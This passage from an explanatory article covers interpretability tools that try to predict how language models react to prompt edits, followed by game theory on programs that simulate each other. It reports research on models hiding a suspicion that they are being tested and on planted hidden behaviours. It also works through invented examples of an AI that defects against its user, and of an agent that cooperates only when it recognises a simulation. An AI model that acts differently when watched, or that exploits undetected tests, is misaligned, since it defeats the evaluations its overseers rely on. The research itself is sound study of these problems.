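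Reading the activations helped Opus's predictions in some cases and hurt them in others. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would stop recommending it if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, and Opus correctly concluded that the reminder would have no effect.

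In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel the user hadn't mentioned, "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped using the name when the default changed. But "xqc" is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions were full of phrases about famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma had come up with the name on its own and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

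### Why the tools missed the causes

To predict the effect of an edit, the predictor has to know that the target behaved as it did because it represented a certain feature of the prompt. Knowing only that it represented the feature and then behaved that way isn't enough. The team had Opus 4.8 search the natural-language autoencoder's output for explicit statements of such causal links, and it found one for only three of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. The share rose only to 1.2% when the team included the descriptions for every word in the conversation, so the choice of words to inspect doesn't explain the low rate.

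Weaker clues were more common. The output contained some support for the claim in 47% of true cases and 30% of false ones. But adding these clues to predictions made from the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so the conversation already contained nearly all the useful information in them.

This also explains the success with planted behaviour. In the secret-word game, the word never appears in the prompt, so an investigator can look for any concept that is active in the model but missing from the text. With `randomNum`, the cause is in the prompt along with many other possible causes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar argument in formal terms. Under its definitions, a monitor that reads activations can only do better than one that reads the conversation when the relevant information isn't in the input, as with a secret learned through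 fine-tuning.

Some of the tools' output may just repeat the input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an activation oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that. Such an answer doesn't help a predictor that already has the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues had tested for this by teaching models facts about 100 invented people and then giving the models only a person's name. For the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of questions about that person correctly, compared with 5% for models without the oracle training. The oracles were therefore getting some information beyond the text, but not much.

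A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and developers who forecast behaviour from tests would like to know when it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. On ten of 16 evaluations, their tool found such signs in more than 5% of conversations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned any suspicion. The signs tended to become rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This evidence is indirect, since nobody can observe what the model believed, but a predictor couldn't get this kind of information by reading the conversation.

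Supporters of these tools could reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. The CHIVE team examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used their tool this way. In one, Claude ignored a faulty calculator because it had already worked out the sum itself. The team described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses at the cause. In every case, the cause the tool had revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if a language model can list plausible causes without seeing any activations, the harder job is working out which one is right, which CHIVE tests.

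### Training a model to predict the effect of edits

The team also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. After a conversation, they asked the target whether a given edit would change its behaviour and trained it to answer yes or no. They did this with Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model also ran its own investigations in place of Opus, so it couldn't have improved by learning from a stronger investigator.

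On investigations they hadn't trained on, both models scored within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had access only to the conversation. This was true for ordinary chatbot conversations and for a separate set from an automated safety-testing tool.

The training also helped with planted hints, although the training data contained none. When users gave their own opinion before asking for a moral judgement, the untrained Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where its answer did change and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model, by contrast, never predicted a change before training, and afterwards did so in only 11% of the cases where its answer changed. A model can have a good AUROC and still predict a change too rarely, because AUROC measures only how well it ranks claims.

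The team then ran a cross-training test like the one in *Looking Inward*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and separately on the same number about Llama. For both targets, the other model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself, so the test gave no evidence of privileged access.

Li and colleagues found a large self-advantage with the same two models, but they asked only about removing hints. The CHIVE team suggests that a model may need more data to develop a self-advantage on such varied questions. The questions may also be too hard to answer by self-simulation. The target would have to work out its own response to a reworded conversation. These responses are often long, and Binder and colleagues found that models were bad at predicting properties of their own long responses. If neither model can run the simulation, both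 have to rely on what they learned about the target from the training data, and the other model can learn this as well as the target can.

Changes in behaviour during training probably weren't hiding a self-advantage. The team trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and this version predicted no better.

### What the test leaves open

The predictors could read the target's activations but not change them. Editing the prompt would have let them run the experiment they were supposed to predict, and changing the activations would have come close to that. However, this rule also excludes the kind of intervention that researchers use to check an attribution graph. Reading activations didn't help in this test, but that is little evidence about methods that change them.

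All three tools also work only on activations. The link between a cause and a behaviour might be visible in the target's weights or circuits, or it might be in the activations but need a better tool to find it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made some progress on such a tool by using activations from several layers and positions and reducing false claims. This improved results on their auditing tests, one of which checks whether the tool can identify that a hint misled a model. But they also found that training an autoencoder for longer could make it worse at some of these tests.

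Anyone who can run the target can answer CHIVE's questions by making the edit and seeing what happens. The questions are stand-ins for harder ones that nobody can check this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected an answer. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, there is less reason to trust it on the harder ones, although the tools may be better suited to those because the cause isn't in the text.

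Finally, nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them. Predictors do seem to have some room for improvement. On the claims with vaguer causes, which the team filtered out of the main test, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus scored 0.822.

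## When two programs simulate each other

Most targets discussed so far would have acted the same way whether or not anyone was simulating them. But in a negotiation or a game, the target may also be predicting the simulator. The target's action then depends on what it expects the simulator to do, which in turn depends on how the simulator expects the target to act.

Game theorists study this problem in *program games*. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and the programs then choose the actions. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can cooperate or defect. Here are the payoffs, with the first program's payoff given first:

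| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither program could read the other's code, defecting would score higher whatever the other did, so both would defect and score 1. If the programs can read each other's code, the players can both submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Both then score 3, and a player who switched to another program would score at most 1. The pair is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

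But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two people who wrote slightly different versions of this program would defect against each other. Even an extra space in the code would be enough. Responding to what the opponent's program does, rather than how it is written, would be more robust, and the obvious way to find out what it does is to run it.

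### An endless regress

Suppose program A runs program B, with A's own code as B's input, and then copies B's action. This works if B doesn't simulate anything. But if B follows the same rule, it starts by running A, which starts by running B, and so on without end, and no copy ever chooses an action.

Let $p$ be the probability that A cooperates and $q$ the probability that B does. The two rules require only that $p = q$, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them. Nothing in the programs selects one over the other, so a faster computer wouldn't help determine which occurs.

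Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved both problems by adding a small chance of cooperating without looking. His program, known as the ε-grounded FairBot, works like this:

1. With probability $\varepsilon$, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program, with this program's code as its input.
3. Copy the action that the simulated opponent chose.

When two such programs meet, A might run B, which might run another copy of A, which might then cooperate immediately. The simulated B copies that action, and the real A copies B. However long the chain gets, it ends in cooperation, and every program above the end copies it. In terms of probabilities, the rules are now

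$$p = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q, \qquad q = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p$$

and the only solution is $p = q = 1$. If the programs defected in the first step instead, they would always defect.

The chain contains exactly $n$ simulations with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n\varepsilon$, so the average number is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is $0.95/0.05 = 19$ for each player, although about one chain in 20 has at least 58. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), which discusses this work, the interviewer Daniel Filan called the back-and-forth a little wasteful. Oesterheld replied that software could sometimes detect the pattern in advance and work out the result without making the calls.

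A program can also search for proofs about its opponent. For instance, it could cooperate if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate whenever the program itself does. It can prove this about the ε-grounded program, which either cooperates immediately or copies its opponent's move, so the two cooperate. But Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas anyone who has the network can run it.

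### How large the chance of blind cooperation can be

A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the chain shorter but also gives the opponent more cooperation for free. Suppose the opponent cooperates with a fixed probability $q$, and its real action is independent of what it did in the simulation. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability $c = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q$, and the opponent's expected payoff is

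$$U(q) = 3qc + (1-q)\,[5c + (1-c)]$$

Substituting for $c$ gives

$$U(q) = 1 + 4\varepsilon + (3-5\varepsilon)\,q - (1-\varepsilon)\,q^2$$

This curve bends downwards, so full cooperation is the opponent's best choice only if the curve is still rising, or has just levelled off, at $q = 1$. The slope there is

$$U'(1) = (3-5\varepsilon) - 2(1-\varepsilon) = 1 - 3\varepsilon$$

which is at least zero only if $\varepsilon \le 1/3$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an opponent gets 3 by always cooperating and 1.2 by always defecting. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the best choice is to cooperate half the time, which earns 3.125.

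The ε-grounded program loses very little to an opponent that always defects. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it gets 0.95 on average, compared with the 1 it would get by defecting too. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

It also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Filan found this sad, especially if the "opponent" is an object that nobody designed to be strategic. Oesterheld was less sure, because a program that looks unconditionally cooperative may be part of a larger strategy that rewards those who don't exploit it. The behavior is also hard to fix, because the program would have to check how the opponent responds to both cooperation and defection. With two simulations at each step, the number of simulations can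 grow out of control.

### Three or more players

The same thing happens in a three-player game if each program simulates both of the others. Each simulation starts $2(1-\varepsilon)$ new ones on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ that is 1.9, so the tenth level would contain about 600 simulations. If each program makes one random draw and then either acts or simulates both opponents, the process never ends in about 95% of games. It is guaranteed to end only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/2.

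Simulating one opponent at random avoids this but can lose essential information. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can punish one of them by taking 3 from it and giving it to the other. If players 2 and 3 both cooperate and player 1 punishes neither, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes it. Its payoff falls below 6, to 5, only if player 1 punishes it and player 3 also defects. So to deter defection, player 3 should defect in response, and player 1 should punish whoever defected first. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was responding to player 3.

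Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by deciding the depth of the simulation in advance. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, and the position of the first number below $\varepsilon$ sets the number of levels. When a program simulates the others, it removes numbers from the start of the sequence, so the simulated programs have fewer levels left. The process therefore has to end, and each program has access to everything that happened on the levels below it.

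With this shared randomness, they prove a *folk theorem*, a type of result known from repeated games. In equilibrium, these programs can reach any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player more than the others could limit them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that limit is 1, so the theorem covers mutual cooperation and also a lopsided deal in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.8 respectively.

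If the programs have only private random numbers, the new programs still reach more outcomes than Oesterheld's original, but Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program can reach every outcome that exact-copy comparison can. The folk theorem still holds in games where each player's payoff is a sum of contributions from each player's action, such as the three-player example. Nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes are possible in other games.

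### Paying to simulate

Often only one side can simulate the other, and doing so costs something. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse this with a story about Alice, who has $100,000 in savings. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI, and she then trusts it only if it cooperated in the simulation. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

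| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always have the AI cooperate, and she would waste $7,000. But if she stopped simulating and trusted the AI, Bobble would have it defect. So in an equilibrium where she uses simulation, she must use it only some of the time, and Bobble must sometimes have the AI defect.

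Let $d$ be the probability that the AI defects. Alice is willing to mix trusting and simulating only if they pay the same:

$$25(1-d) - 100d = 25(1-d) - 7$$

so $d = 0.07$. Bobble gets 25 if the AI cooperates, and 150 if it defects and Alice hasn't simulated it. Bobble is therefore indifferent if she trusts blindly with probability $25/150 = 1/6$ and simulates with probability 5/6. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas without simulation she would have walked out.

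Alice would simulate just as often if simulation were cheaper, because her rate of 5/6 depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If the price fell to $1,000, the AI would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%. The bad equilibrium, in which Alice expects the AI to defect and walks out without simulating it, would still be possible.

In other games, being able to simulate makes the simulator worse off. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, where the simulator chooses the row and her payoff comes first:

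| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so she chooses Down and gets 2. Now suppose a subsidy leads her to always simulate him. He can then expect her to answer Left with Down, which gives him 1, and Right with Up, which gives him 2. He chooses Right, and she gets 1 plus the subsidy. If she instead has to pay to simulate, the original equilibrium remains, but there is also one in which she gets less than 1.

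They also show that simulation can leave both players worse off if cooperation depends on the target's privacy. In an invented example, an AI can join a project with Alice, which earns each of them 10, but it has to protect its funds with one of ten codes. Alice gets one guess at the code, and if she is right she takes 50 from the AI. Without simulation, joining is worth 5 to the AI on average and 15 to Alice. Now suppose she can pay 9 to simulate the AI and learn its choice, but must decide whether to do so before she knows if it has joined. The AI can no longer join every time, because she would always simulate it and take the 50. In equilibrium she simulates it one time in nine, and it joins only 20% of the time. Its average payoff falls to 0 and hers to 3.

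### A target that randomises

In these examples, Alice learns exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the AI uses random numbers that Alice can't reproduce. She can then learn how often the AI cooperates, but not what it will do this time.

This removes the benefit of simulation from a version of the trust game in which cooperation gives each side $20,000 and defection moves $100,000 from Alice to the AI's owner. If the AI always cooperates, its owner can lower its cooperation rate to 99%, and Alice will still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the rate to $100/120$, or about 83%, where Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the AI. She then can't recover even a small simulation cost, so she won't simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her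 to walk out.

Simulation helps again if Alice can also trust the AI partially. In one example, partial trust gives each side $10,000 if the AI cooperates and moves $25,000 from Alice to the AI's owner if it defects. If the cooperation rate falls below about 88%, Alice switches to partial trust, which is worse for the owner, so he has a reason to keep the rate from falling further. At 88%, full trust is worth nearly $6,000 to her, more than enough to pay for a cheap simulation.

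Unpredictable randomness can also protect cooperation that depends on privacy. In the example with the codes, Alice would learn from the simulation only that the AI picks a code at random, so the AI could safely join.

### Recursive joint simulation

The two agents could also watch the same simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that simulates the agents in the situation they are about to face and shows both of them the result before they choose. If there is only one simulation, agents who have seen it know they are in the real game, where their choice can no longer influence the other agent, so they defect.

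The device therefore gives the simulated agents access to simulations too. To prevent an infinite chain, it rejects each request with a small probability $r$, such as 1%. The agents at the deepest level act without seeing anything. Those one level up see what the deepest agents did and then act, and so on up to the real agents. Only the real agents' actions earn payoffs.

An agent that has just watched 40 nested simulations may be real, or it may be in the forty-first simulation. The probability that it is real is $r$, because that is the chance that the chain stopped exactly there. Suppose both agents follow *grim trigger*, which means that they cooperate unless they have seen the other one defect. With $r = 0.01$ and the payoffs above, an agent that defects has a 1% chance of getting 5. Otherwise it was in a simulation, every agent above it will see the defection, and the real game will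 end in mutual defection. Its expected payoff is

$$0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.04$$

compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooperation is an equilibrium as long as $r$ is no more than 1/2.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to playing the original game over and over. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the expected payoff is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r(1-r)^t u_t$$

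where $u_t$ is the payoff from the actions at level $t$, counting from the deepest. This is the standard formula for a repeated game in which each round counts slightly less than the one before. Folk theorems for repeated games therefore apply here as well, including the unpleasant ones. For example, one agent could use grim trigger to force the other to accept being defected against whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

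### Exact code, affordable runs and undetectable simulations

These results assume that the simulator has the target's exact decision procedure. Kovarik and colleagues note that for a language model, this includes the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. Companies usually keep some of these private, and a player without them must learn from the target's behaviour instead. The simulator must also be sure that the code it received is the code the target will run.

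The runs must also require a manageable amount of computation. Nineteen nested runs of a short program require very little, but a language-model agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a single task. A known limit on the number of runs can destroy cooperation in recursive joint simulation. If everybody knows that the device stops at 1,000 levels, agents who see 1,000 simulations know that they are real and will defect. Agents who see 999 then have nothing to gain from cooperating either, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level, down to the first.

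Finally, the target must be unable to tell a simulation from reality, or at least unable to act on the difference. An opponent that cooperates only when it recognises a simulation can exploit the ε-grounded program. Suppose it always defects in the real game and recognises a share $s$ of simulations. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability $c = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)s$, and the opponent gets $1 + 4c$, which is more than 3 if $c$ is above 1/2. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the opponent only has to recognise about 48% of simulations. This is a serious problem for the theory because current language models often recognise tests.

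### Language models that read each other's strategies

Until recently, few programs could make sense of arbitrary code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly. Language models are much better at interpreting code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Models did worse on strategies that use randomness, as the ε-grounded program does. The test involved no regress, because the opponent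 cooperated regardless of what the strategy did.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage the models could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The programs could also analyse the opponent's current code while they ran. They did this most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of play instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models tended to settle on simple programs similar to tit for tat. This was a sensible choice because each stage lasted ten rounds, so a program could respond to earlier moves without simulating its opponent. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the models would play a single round, where mutual simulation matters most.

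In a game about collecting coins, one program simulated its opponent. For each move it could make, it predicted the opponent's reply, then chose the move with the best result. It predicted the replies with a simple greedy rule instead of running the opponent's code, so there was no risk of a regress.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid the regress by holding one program fixed while a language model improves the other. The model reads the opponent's code, writes a response, and revises it using the game's results and tests for bugs. They use readable programs because giving one neural network the weights of another would take a lot of computation and be hard to interpret. They report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together.

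Glass's experiment includes the regress. One player, the dictator, can share a sum of money equally or keep it all. The strategies are short documents in English, and a language model determines from both players' documents whether the dictator's strategy implies sharing or keeping the money. One of the nine strategies, Mirror, shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and keeping are both consistent with the text, as with the two programs that only copy each other.

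Claude Opus 4.6 decided that Mirror would share with itself, and Mirror narrowly finished first in the tournament. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 79 and 78 of Opus's 81 decisions, and none of the disagreements involved Mirror. Glass attributes the cooperative result to the judge rather than to the strategy. In Oesterheld's program, a line of code guarantees cooperation, but here cooperation depends on how a language model reads an ambiguous rule. If each player used a different judge, one might share while the other took everything. Replacing "share" and "take" with neutral labels would help show whether the models choose the cooperative reading because of the payoffs or the words.
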